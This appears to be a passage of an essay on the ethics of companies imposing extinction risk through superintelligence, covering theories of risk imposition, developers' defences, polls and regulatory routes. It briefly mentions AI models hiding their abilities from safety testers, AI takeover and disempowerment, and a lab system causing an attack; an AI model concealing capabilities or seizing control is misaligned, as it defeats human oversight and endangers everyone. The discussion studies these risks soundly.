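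Nozick thought that people forbidden to take risks may also deserve compensation. If others forbid someone with epilepsy to drive, she loses an ordinary and important part of life, so they should compensate her, perhaps by paying for taxis. He didn't extend this to people who want to play Russian roulette on others. On his view, a company forbidden to build superintelligence would probably have no claim either, since building it isn't something people ordinarily do.

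### Exchanging risks fairly

Hansson starts from a presumption that each person has a right not to be put at risk, and asks when others may override it. Drivers endanger each other, but each gets to drive in return. More generally, Hansson would permit a risk if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed. Someone who never drives may still benefit from ambulances and deliveries. The sleeping stranger gets nothing from the roulette player, so this principle gives the right answer in both original cases.

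Much depends on what counts as a system. If the system is modern society as a whole, which benefits nearly everyone, somebody could add a pointless danger to it and claim that it still works to everyone's advantage. A defender of Hansson can answer that we should compare the system with and without the added risk. Developers of superintelligence would then have to show that the extra danger brings each person an extra benefit compared with a world that uses weaker and safer AI.

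They would also have trouble showing that the exchange is mutual, because ordinary people can't expose AI companies to a comparable danger in return. The companies' staff share the risk, but so does the taxi driver who jumps the bridge, and that doesn't make the jump fair to his passengers.

The developers' case would be considerably stronger if everyone were guaranteed the new medicine and a share of the wealth. Hansson's principle might then permit even a fairly large risk, as long as it was below each person's break-even probability and no safer system offered as much. Without the guarantee, people who gain nothing are in much the same position as the sleeper.

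### Whether anyone could reasonably object

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if anyone could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. On this theory, called contractualism, we compare people's complaints one at a time and don't add them up, so a million mild headaches can't outweigh one death.

With risky policies, the result depends on whether we compare complaints before or after we know who has been lucky. In Johann Frick's best-known example, a million children will die of a disease unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save all of them but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die.

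Frick defends the ex ante view, on which we compare people's prospects beforehand. The riskier vaccine gives every child better prospects, because a 0.1% risk of death is better than a paralysed leg, so no child has a good complaint against it. On the ex post view, we compare how people end up. Each of the 1,000 children who would die with the riskier vaccine has a stronger complaint than any child who would have a paralysed leg with the safer one, so doctors should use the safer one.

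The ex post view looks too strict because it seems to prohibit air travel. Flying will certainly kill someone eventually, and no passenger would lose as much from a ban as that person loses. Holm (2018), in *The Luckless and the Doomed*, maintains that the view could still be correct, but accepts that its defenders have to explain why it doesn't prohibit many valuable activities.

The ex ante view looks too lax. Suppose doctors could save many lives by choosing one person by lottery and performing a fatal experiment on her. This policy might improve everyone's prospects before the lottery, in which case the view would seem to permit it. Frick replies that doctors must be able to justify each stage of a policy when they carry it out, and when they begin the experiment they know whom they are about to kill.

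Rüger argues in *On Ex Ante Contractualism* that the view has other consequences that most contractualists would find very hard to accept. Suikkanen objects in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* that ex ante views give moral weight to whether we know who the victims will be. If a test could identify the 1,000 children in advance, the riskier vaccine would become impermissible, even though just as many would die.

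### When everyone has the same fate

Frick's example has a lucky majority and an unlucky minority. A risk of extinction creates no such division, because each person's chance of dying is the same as the chance that everyone dies. The table compares two policies that each give all eight billion people a one-in-a-million risk of death.

| | Separate risks | One shared risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
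| Each person's risk | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that somebody dies | almost 100% | 1 in a million |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 1 in a million |

On the ex ante view, these policies are equivalent, since everyone's prospects are the same. On a simple ex post view, the separate risks are much harder to justify, because they will certainly kill somebody, while the shared risk will almost certainly kill nobody. Most people would consider the shared risk worse, since only it could end humanity.

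Ex post contractualists can avoid this result by multiplying each complaint by the probability that somebody will have it. If the risk of extinction is 10%, a complaint about dying then counts at a tenth of its full strength. The ex ante view gives it the same weight, because each person's own risk of dying is also 10%. Most of the dispute about extinction therefore disappears. The views still disagree about the vaccine, because the chance that some child dies is nearly 100% but each child's risk is only 0.1%.

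On either view, extinction still differs from the vaccine case in one way. Doctors who had used the riskier vaccine could point to 999,000 healthy children when they explained their choice to the parents of the others. After an extinction, the only winners would be people who had enjoyed AI's benefits for a while before they died. So the defence of the gamble has to rest on what each person stood to gain for herself. The gamble then resembles one that a person takes with her own life, except that someone else decides to take it.

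In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, Steuwer proposes reducing a person's complaint only if the harm is objectively a matter of chance, not if people just don't know whether it will happen. Suppose the vaccine kills exactly the children who have a certain gene. Each child's objective risk is then 0% or 100%, even if nobody knows which, so the 1,000 children with the gene keep their full complaint.

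AI risk may be partly of this kind. Whether present methods can align a superintelligence may already be settled. If they can't, everyone's objective risk is high and a 10% estimate mostly expresses ignorance. But doctors know that some of the children are doomed, while nobody knows whether AI dooms everyone or no one. A developer who accepted Steuwer's view would still need the 10% estimate to decide what to do.

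Suikkanen offers a compromise that counts both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live with. On his view, people could object to spending years under a serious threat of extinction even if extinction never happens.

Contractualists compare complaints one at a time, so they can't give extra weight to the fact that everyone would die. For them, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction gives each person the same complaint as a one-in-a-million risk to her alone. They therefore can't appeal to the total of 8,000 expected deaths, which Häggström calls "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Häggström himself doesn't treat this calculation as decisive, because it multiplies a tiny probability by a vast loss.

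They also have little reason to pay for small reductions in the risk. If a project lowers everyone's risk of dying in an extinction by 1 in 10,000, each person's claim to it is much weaker than a dying child's claim to a cure. Scanlon meant his theory to cover only what people owe to each other, so it allows for other reasons to care about the survival of humanity.

### People who would gain little

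The table adds a 5% risk of extinction to the earlier example, in which only a tenth of the population becomes ten times richer (6.9 units instead of 6). It shows how taking this gamble changes people's expected utility compared with declining it.

| | Only a tenth of people gain | The same wealth, shared equally |
|---|---|---|
| Someone in the lucky tenth | +0.56 | +0.15 |
| Anyone else | −0.30 | +0.15 |

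If only a tenth of people gain, the gamble is bad on average and leaves the other nine tenths worse off. Yet an ex ante contractualist who follows the strongest individual claim should prefer it to declining, because each person who gains has a claim worth 0.56 to go ahead, while each of the others has a claim worth only 0.30 to decline. The number of people with each claim makes no difference. This rule would permit the gamble at any risk below about 7%, whereas maximizing average utility would permit it only below 1.5%.

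Sharing the wealth gives a better result than the unequal gamble. It raises the prospects of the nine tenths by 0.45 each and lowers those of the lucky tenth by 0.41 each, so the majority now have the stronger claim. The margin is narrow and the numbers are only illustrative, but a developer who could share the gains and didn't would struggle to justify the gamble to the people left out. Many contractualists would also say that exposing someone to a risk of death is worse than denying someone wealth, which could rule out the unequal gamble altogether.

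After an ordinary accident, the victims could ask for compensation. Endörfer argues in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* that ex ante contractualism can't explain why victims should be compensated even when the activity is useful enough to permit. Nothing can be put right after extinction, so before launch, developers would have to provide anything they owe to people who gain little.

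### People who would refuse

Some people would refuse even if they stood to gain. A woman may care more about her children's survival than about wealth, or she may not believe the official estimate of the risk. Hansson's overview *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* defends such distrust. For a non-expert, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be the largest part of the danger, and it isn't irrational to take it into account.

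Scanlon avoids the problem of the veto by counting only reasonable objections. If every refusal counted, the most cautious person on Earth would set the limit. Not wanting one's children to die is surely a reasonable ground for objecting, and many different attitudes to risk are reasonable too. One reasonable objection is enough to defeat a principle, so at first sight the lowest reasonable limit should apply. Häggström doesn't state his own Faust parameter, but says it is far below the present risk, which he estimates to be a double-digit percentage.

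People dying of diseases that AI might cure can also object to any principle that forbids building it. Whether their complaint is as strong as that of the people put at risk depends on whether endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue someone already in danger. Most philosophers who believe in rights think it is. On their view, a person who refuses the risk has a stronger claim than a person who wants to go ahead, even if both have as much at stake. Bostrom's calculation leaves out this difference because it counts a lost year of life the same whether a person loses it to AI or old age.

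### People who are not yet born

Future generations can dominate expected-utility calculations, but most of these people don't count in theories based on rights or complaints. If humanity dies out, they will never exist, and someone who never exists has no rights to violate and can't reject a principle.

Children born before the catastrophe do have a claim. If developers take a gamble in 2027 and a child born in 2030 dies because of it in 2040, she has the same complaint as anyone else. Hiding a bomb in a primary school is no less wrong if it is set to go off in ten years, after all the present pupils have left.

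Permanent disempowerment is more puzzling, because people would go on being born under the rule of AI. A takeover is a large enough event to change who has children with whom, so without it almost none of those people would have existed, and others would have been born instead. They therefore couldn't say that the takeover had made them worse off. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

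The most convincing reply is that we can wrong people without making them worse off. A child born into slavery has a complaint against slavery, even if she would never have existed without it. If people also have a right to a say in their own future, those born after an AI takeover would have a claim against whoever risked it.

It follows that unborn people may have a stronger claim against disempowerment than against extinction, although most people think that extinction is worse. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to think that rights and complaints don't cover everything that is bad about extinction. (Some philosophers conclude that we should simply count future lives. Häggström has some sympathy with that view, but now considers it an impractical detour, since AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030.)

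### What philosophers have said about AI developers

Theories of risk imposition mostly come from examples like vaccines, cars and factories, so applying them to extinction takes some interpretation. Häggström writes directly about AI companies and concludes that it is morally impermissible for them to keep building more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees that it won't kill everyone.

He bases this on his high estimate of the risk and on his view that developers must convincingly show that the danger is small before they release a system, rather than on a theory of rights or contractualism. He argues that safety tests can't show this because no finite number of tests covers every situation a model will encounter. A model clever enough to be dangerous may also be clever enough to hide its abilities, so the testers have to trust the system they are testing. They also have to use it before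 anyone knows that it is safe.

Häggström's argument fits an older distinction between recklessness and malice. Someone who drops a brick from a tall building without checking for people below does wrong, even if he means no harm. If Häggström is right about the tests, AI developers do check for danger first, but they can't tell from their tests whether it is there.

Häggström wrote in August 2025 about the coming release of GPT-5. OpenAI released it that month, and no catastrophe followed. This doesn't show that the release was permissible, just as surviving Russian roulette doesn't show that it was acceptable to play. But his comparison with the taxi is incomplete. The 1% in his story is the risk of that particular jump, whereas his double-digit estimate is for the danger from AI in general, and he gives no separate figure for GPT-5. Somebody who thought GPT-5 carried a one-in-a-trillion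 risk could accept all of his principles and still release it.

The AI Frontiers commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) claims that many people in AI companies lean towards total utilitarianism, the theory that we should maximize the sum of wellbeing across all sentient beings. Such people might risk human extinction for the chance of creating enormous numbers of happy AIs. Someone who only adds up wellbeing has no principled way to rule this out, but a rights theorist or a contractualist does, at least for AIs that don't exist yet, because beings that nobody has created have no claim to be created.

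The commentary's evidence about the people themselves is much weaker. It relies largely on their personal and professional ties to effective altruism, and on one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they think AI will be morally superior. The commentary also acknowledges that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. Total utilitarianism can also make a developer more cautious, because it counts the future people who will never live if humanity dies out.

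## Who may decide for everyone

On 8 September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". His posts on X reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

Coxon objected to who was taking the gamble as well as to its size. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thinks the companies' safety work is inadequate for the pressure they are under, though he didn't call it fake, and he thinks private companies shouldn't decide alone to build such systems. Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reports his view that many people at OpenAI haven't grasped what is at stake, while people at Anthropic understand the danger but believe that someone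 less careful will build such systems first if they stop. He called this a "hubristic gamble" and said that nobody should decide to take it in a company's internal chat.

Someone can make this complaint whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*. He still intends to keep building AI.

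### The developers' defences

Amodei gives the three defences that developers usually offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that not building AI "deprives humanity of benefits or simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that November, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", and says that a careful company can "reduce the overall risk from AI" compared with a world without that company.

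The first defence, that others would build it anyway, is plausible as a prediction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. One company's withdrawal would presumably gain even less time.

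But the defence works only while the others keep building. Each company is one of the rivals that the others cite, and if they all stopped together, none would fall behind. A company that relies on this defence should therefore welcome a rule that binds everyone. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined, and presumes that he wouldn't. If Zvi is right, Amodei's case for building rests on the other two defences.

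Predicting that others will build advanced AI anyway doesn't give a developer permission to impose the risk on everyone. If ten drivers are waiting to race through a village, one of them can't claim the villagers' consent because the other nine would race anyway.

#### Whether a careful company lowers the total risk

A careful company might build a safer superintelligence than its rivals would, but its arrival might also make them hurry. Let r be the risk of catastrophe if the company never enters the race. If it does enter, let s be the chance that it builds superintelligence first, a the risk if it does, and b the risk if a rival does. Entering lowers the total risk only if

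s × a + (1 − s) × b < r

Suppose r is 20%, a is 10%, and each year of safety research cuts the rivals' risk by a tenth. If the new competition brings superintelligence forward by two years, the rivals lose two years of research, and b rises to 20%/0.9², or 24.7%. The table shows the total risk, which was 20% without the careful company.

| Chance that the careful company is first | No speed-up | Two years sooner | Four years sooner |
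|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% | 21.8% | 26.4% |
| 50% | 15% | 17.3% | 20.2% |
| 80% | 12% | 12.9% | 14.1% |

A company with a one-in-five chance of winning does harm if it speeds up the race by two years, even though it is twice as safe as its rivals were. A likely winner can speed up the race much more and still reduce the risk. To use the second defence, a developer therefore has to estimate both its own safety and its effect on its rivals' speed.

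These figures assume that the danger ends once someone has built superintelligence safely. If the rivals then build their own, and the two risks are independent, the total risk is 1 − (1 − a) × (1 − b), where a is the careful company's risk and b is its rivals'. With a at 10%, the total stays below 20% only if b is below about 11%, so the careful company's participation would have to nearly halve its rivals' risk.

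Amodei gives reasons to think it could. He expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against careless AI. He also describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. When people accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. In one public example, Anthropic promised outside evaluators access like an employee's, and OpenAI then promised the same.

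Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports its strategy overall, but nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. That gives it a strong motive to estimate s high and the speed-up low. An outside body could at least check the estimates if Anthropic published them.

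If the second defence is true, it also largely answers Coxon, because a company that lowers everyone's risk isn't adding to it. But every developer can make this claim about itself, and they can't all be safer than the average of their rivals.

#### Whether the benefits are too large to forgo

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The break-even calculations showed that such benefits could justify a considerable risk, at least for people alive today. But the cures would be worth just as much if a parliament had authorized the project, so their value doesn't show that a company should make the decision.

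Amodei argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build it, and he rejects the idea that developing it is a throw of "cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. He is surely right, but this gives people a stronger reason to care who makes those choices. He says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. However, the company itself would judge whether that condition had been met, and the people exposed to the risk cannot overrule it.

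### Who could have the authority

The best argument for letting a company decide is that its staff know the systems and can act quickly. *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei) compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Knowledge and speed are good reasons to consult a company, but they don't give it the right to decide for everyone, just as surgeons who know more than their patients still need their consent. When a company decides, only its managers and owners have a say, and other people can't protect themselves from extinction by refusing to buy its products.

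A national government can bind every company on its territory, and in a democracy voters can remove it. But a decision by the US government would give no say to foreigners, who are about 96% of the people exposed. A government may itself also want to win the AI race. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

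A majority vote counts every voter equally, which seems fairer when everyone would share the same fate. It still lets 51% expose the other 49% to a risk of death. Children, who have the most years to lose, couldn't vote, and no electorate covers the whole world. (The same is true in reverse. If 51% vote against superintelligence, the other 49% lose a chance of longer lives.)

Only states acting together could bind everyone able to build superintelligence. They could claim to represent far more of the people at risk than any single government could. But many governments aren't accountable to their citizens, and the most powerful states would probably write the rules. An agreement between the United States and China would cover the leading developers, though less than a quarter of the world's people live in those two countries.

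None of these bodies could get everyone's consent. But if nobody else acts until they have perfect authority, the companies decide.

### What people say when pollsters ask

*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI. The institute ran the survey between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and first gave respondents short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI.

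| What respondents supported | Share |
|---|---|
| No superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or never | 64% |
| No expert-level AI until it is proven safe and controllable | 40% |
| No expert-level AI ever | 17% |
| Development "as quickly as possible" | 5% |
| Slow and heavily regulated development | 73% |
| An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% |

With 2,000 respondents, chance would usually move these percentages by only about two points. The wording matters more, because few people would say they want a technology before anyone has shown it to be safe, and because the 64% who want to hold back superhuman AI include both people who would accept it later and people who never would.

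The answers also don't show how much risk Americans would tolerate. Since nobody can prove that the risk is zero, a person who would accept a one-in-a-million chance of extinction and one who would accept 1% could both choose "until proven safe", although their limits differ by a factor of 10,000. A more useful question would state a probability, the benefits and who would receive them, and vary each between randomly assigned groups. Pollsters would also have to vary the answer format, since people give much lower probabilities when they answer in odds.

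The Institute also asked who should determine the course of advanced AI. International scientific organizations came first and national government agencies a very close second. AI companies and their leaders scored much lower on trust. The Institute also cites an April 2025 Pew Research Center survey, which found that 59% of US adults had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

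Other polls suggest that most people don't often think about AI causing human extinction. The Institute cites a March 2025 YouGov poll in which 37% of Americans said they were concerned that AI could end the human race. But when researchers asked British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, without suggesting any, only about 9% mentioned AI. People may worry about a danger when a pollster mentions it but not think of it unprompted.

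In 2023 YouGov similarly changed one of its polls so that respondents didn't have to take the danger from AI for granted. It listed AI alongside eight other possible causes of extinction and first asked how likely AI was to end humanity. It asked how concerned respondents were only if they hadn't said this was impossible.

These results are good evidence that few Americans support fast, unregulated development. They are much weaker evidence that Americans support any particular law, and they are no evidence of what people in India or Nigeria want.

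### What could count as public buy-in

Three days after publishing its poll, the Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and there is "strong public buy-in" (quoted in Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*).

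The signatories disagree about much else. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names Prince Harry, Hinton and the conservative commentator Steve Bannon among them. The Center for AI Safety counted more than 50,000 signatures soon after the launch and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. Still, 50,000 people are about 0.0006% of humanity, too few for their signatures to count as the public consent they call for.

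Scientists can estimate the danger, but their agreement that it is small wouldn't give anyone permission to impose it. The second condition lets the public veto even a project that scientists consider safe. Under the first condition, public enthusiasm isn't enough if scientists remain worried.

The Statement's short text doesn't define buy-in or specify whose it has to be. There are several candidates:

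- **Polls** are cheap and can cover many countries, but respondents answer in minutes and nobody is bound by the result.
- **A referendum** gives every voter a say and a clear result. A yes-or-no vote can't easily deal with conditions, though, such as a maximum risk or a guaranteed share of the medicine.
- **Legislation** lets elected representatives set conditions and change them later. Voters rarely choose a representative because of one issue, and companies can lobby the winners.
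- **A citizens' assembly** brings together perhaps a hundred people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts and debate for weeks. Ireland convened one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Its members would understand the question far better than most poll respondents, but nobody elected them.

These methods could also be used in sequence. An assembly could draft the conditions, a parliament could put them into law, and voters could accept or reject the result. That would be a serious form of buy-in for one country. The nearest equivalent for the world would be for many countries, including those that don't build AI, to do something similar before joining a treaty.

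By "strong", the signatories probably mean more than a simple majority. Many constitutions require a two-thirds vote in parliament for changes that are hard to reverse, and extinction can't be reversed. But a higher threshold also lets a smaller minority keep the benefits from everyone else.

### Routes to a decision

#### Letters and voluntary commitments

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately setting the pace of AI progress. Zvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now.

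The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but they agreed on little beyond the text. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis. It also reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

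Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI said it agreed with the idea, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". So the companies accept part of what their first defence implies, at least in principle.

Amodei's September proposal was more specific. Companies would first give outside evaluators permanent access to their work. Companies and governments in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and finally those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. Amodei said pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress, so his proposal falls well short of the ban that the Statement's signatories want.

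He wrote that society "must have a say in how this technology is used", which is less than a say in whether anyone builds superintelligence. Under his plan, the public would influence that decision mainly through governments, in the later and harder steps. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk endorsed the proposal but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold back what they developed. Holding back a product wouldn't help if the danger came from a system inside the laboratory, as it did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

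On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls inside each company, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor, and an independent committee of the board. The Accord has no common auditor or set method of testing. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that it is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

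An auditor under the Accord can find that a company's controls don't work, but the public gets no vote on how much risk the controls should allow. A company that breaks its promise faces embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger.

#### Laws

In November Amodei went further and outlined a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. He also wants US states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. In December Zvi wrote that the companies weren't giving evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. If both companies say they believe in the promise and still weaken it this quickly, a legal duty would probably make a difference.

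Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a stricter law. According to the Los Angeles Times, his Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would prohibit developing superintelligence until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Congress would authorize the ban, and the regulator would in effect decide when to lift it. Unlike the Statement, the bill would not require separate evidence that the public agreed, unless Congress added that condition. California has created a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent organizations to verify AI systems, both of which could support any of these approaches.

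#### An international agreement

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted a treaty to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. A council led by the United States and China would run it and could admit other powerful states. The treaty would ban training an AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require approval and monitoring for training with more than 10^22. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, four times the proposed maximum.

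The treaty would let people go on using existing AI, but it would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computation. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would watch how people used the chips, and intelligence agencies would look for hidden ones. States that refused to join could face sanctions, and if necessary the coalition would disrupt their projects.

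Such a treaty could therefore bind countries that had no part in writing it. Scher and colleagues limit the number of decision-makers so that the council can respond quickly, which is sensible in an emergency but leaves most of humanity without a vote. They acknowledge that the treaty would mean giving up some benefits of AI and would create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though less than they expect on the present course. They also acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. Alberto reports that China's state-run Global Times treated even Amodei's milder proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China and the United States have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

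#### Making developers pay

Courts could influence the decision without banning anything. Normally a company that may have to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. This incentive fails for extinction, because nobody would be left to sue, and for any disaster that costs more than the company owns.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way round this. If an AI system causes a smaller accident that could have become an uninsurable catastrophe, the court should make the developer pay extra, punitive damages for the larger risk it took. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, H its cost, and q the probability that a smaller accident leads to such a judgment. The developer's expected payment equals the expected harm if the extra damages are

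D = p × H / q

At $10 million per life, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. If a system carried a one-in-a-million risk of extinction and a 10% chance of a smaller accident that ended in court, the damages should be $800 billion. A company expecting such a bill would have good reason to look for ways to reduce the risk without waiting for a regulator to tell it how.

The method fails for the risks that many AI researchers fear. At a 1% risk of extinction, the damages would be $8 quadrillion, far more than the world's yearly output. A company can't lose more than it has, so damages beyond that amount don't deter it further. A government could require insurance, but if no insurer would sell it, the requirement would amount to a ban. And if a catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, the company would never have paid any damages.

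Weil also favours strict liability for the most dangerous AI work, under which a developer pays for harm even if the developer was careful. In a passage Zvi quotes, Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. He doesn't want compliance with AI laws to protect them from lawsuits, and he agrees that liability alone isn't enough.

| Route | Who decides | Who is bound |
|---|---|---|
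| Employees' letter | governments, once they have the tools | nobody yet |
| Amodei's September proposal | companies, then democratic governments, then other states | companies that volunteer, and later those that governments compel |
| White House Accord | each company and its own board | six companies, but not legally |
| Sanders's bill | Congress, then a federal regulator | developers under US law |
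| Treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues | the United States and China, perhaps with other powerful states | all states, some of them under pressure |
| Liability | each company, with courts setting the price after an accident | companies that the courts can reach |

The companies have accepted the routes that leave most of the decision to them. Taking the decision away from them would require a government willing to compel them by law, and stopping developers in other countries as well would require several such governments.

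### People who would pay for a ban

A ban also imposes a loss on some people who haven't agreed to it. Someone with an incurable disease might accept a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of a cure, and a ban would take that chance away. A poor farmer in a country without an AI company might gain more from cheap medicine and abundant goods than any American, but neither the US Congress nor a council of great powers would have to ask her. She has as much reason to object that a few governments are gambling with her life as Coxon has to object that a few companies are gambling with his.

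If superintelligence would prevent even one in ten of the 62 million deaths each year, a ten-year ban on it would lead to about 62 million preventable deaths. The ban would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many lives. A ban that delayed superintelligence but produced no better safety research would let people die without making extinction less likely.

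Even if it is worse to endanger people than to fail to rescue them, the sick can reply that a government that bans superintelligence not only fails to rescue them but also uses force to stop others from trying, like a coastguard who turns back a volunteer lifeboat.

That objection is strong if the lifeboat endangers only its own crew, but much weaker if it has to steer through a crowd of swimmers. Superintelligence resembles the second case because it would expose everyone to the risk. Regulators already keep untested drugs from dying patients who would willingly take them, even though those drugs mostly endanger the patients themselves, and a rule that protects other people is easier to defend. The sick can fairly ask that the ban be no wider or longer than the danger requires, but they probably can't demand that others accept a substantial risk of death for their sake.

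A government could also reduce what it takes from them by exempting medical AI that carries little risk of a takeover, and by redirecting some of the money that now goes into the AI race to ordinary research. The companies' investors would lose money too, but they can recover from that.

A ban is easier to reverse than extinction, but lifting it would not help people who had died while it was in force. It could also remain after the reasons for it had gone, since under the Statement's conditions a lasting disagreement among scientists would keep it in place for generations who never voted for it. Legislators could include an expiry date, so that every few years they would have to justify renewing the ban to the people waiting for it to end.
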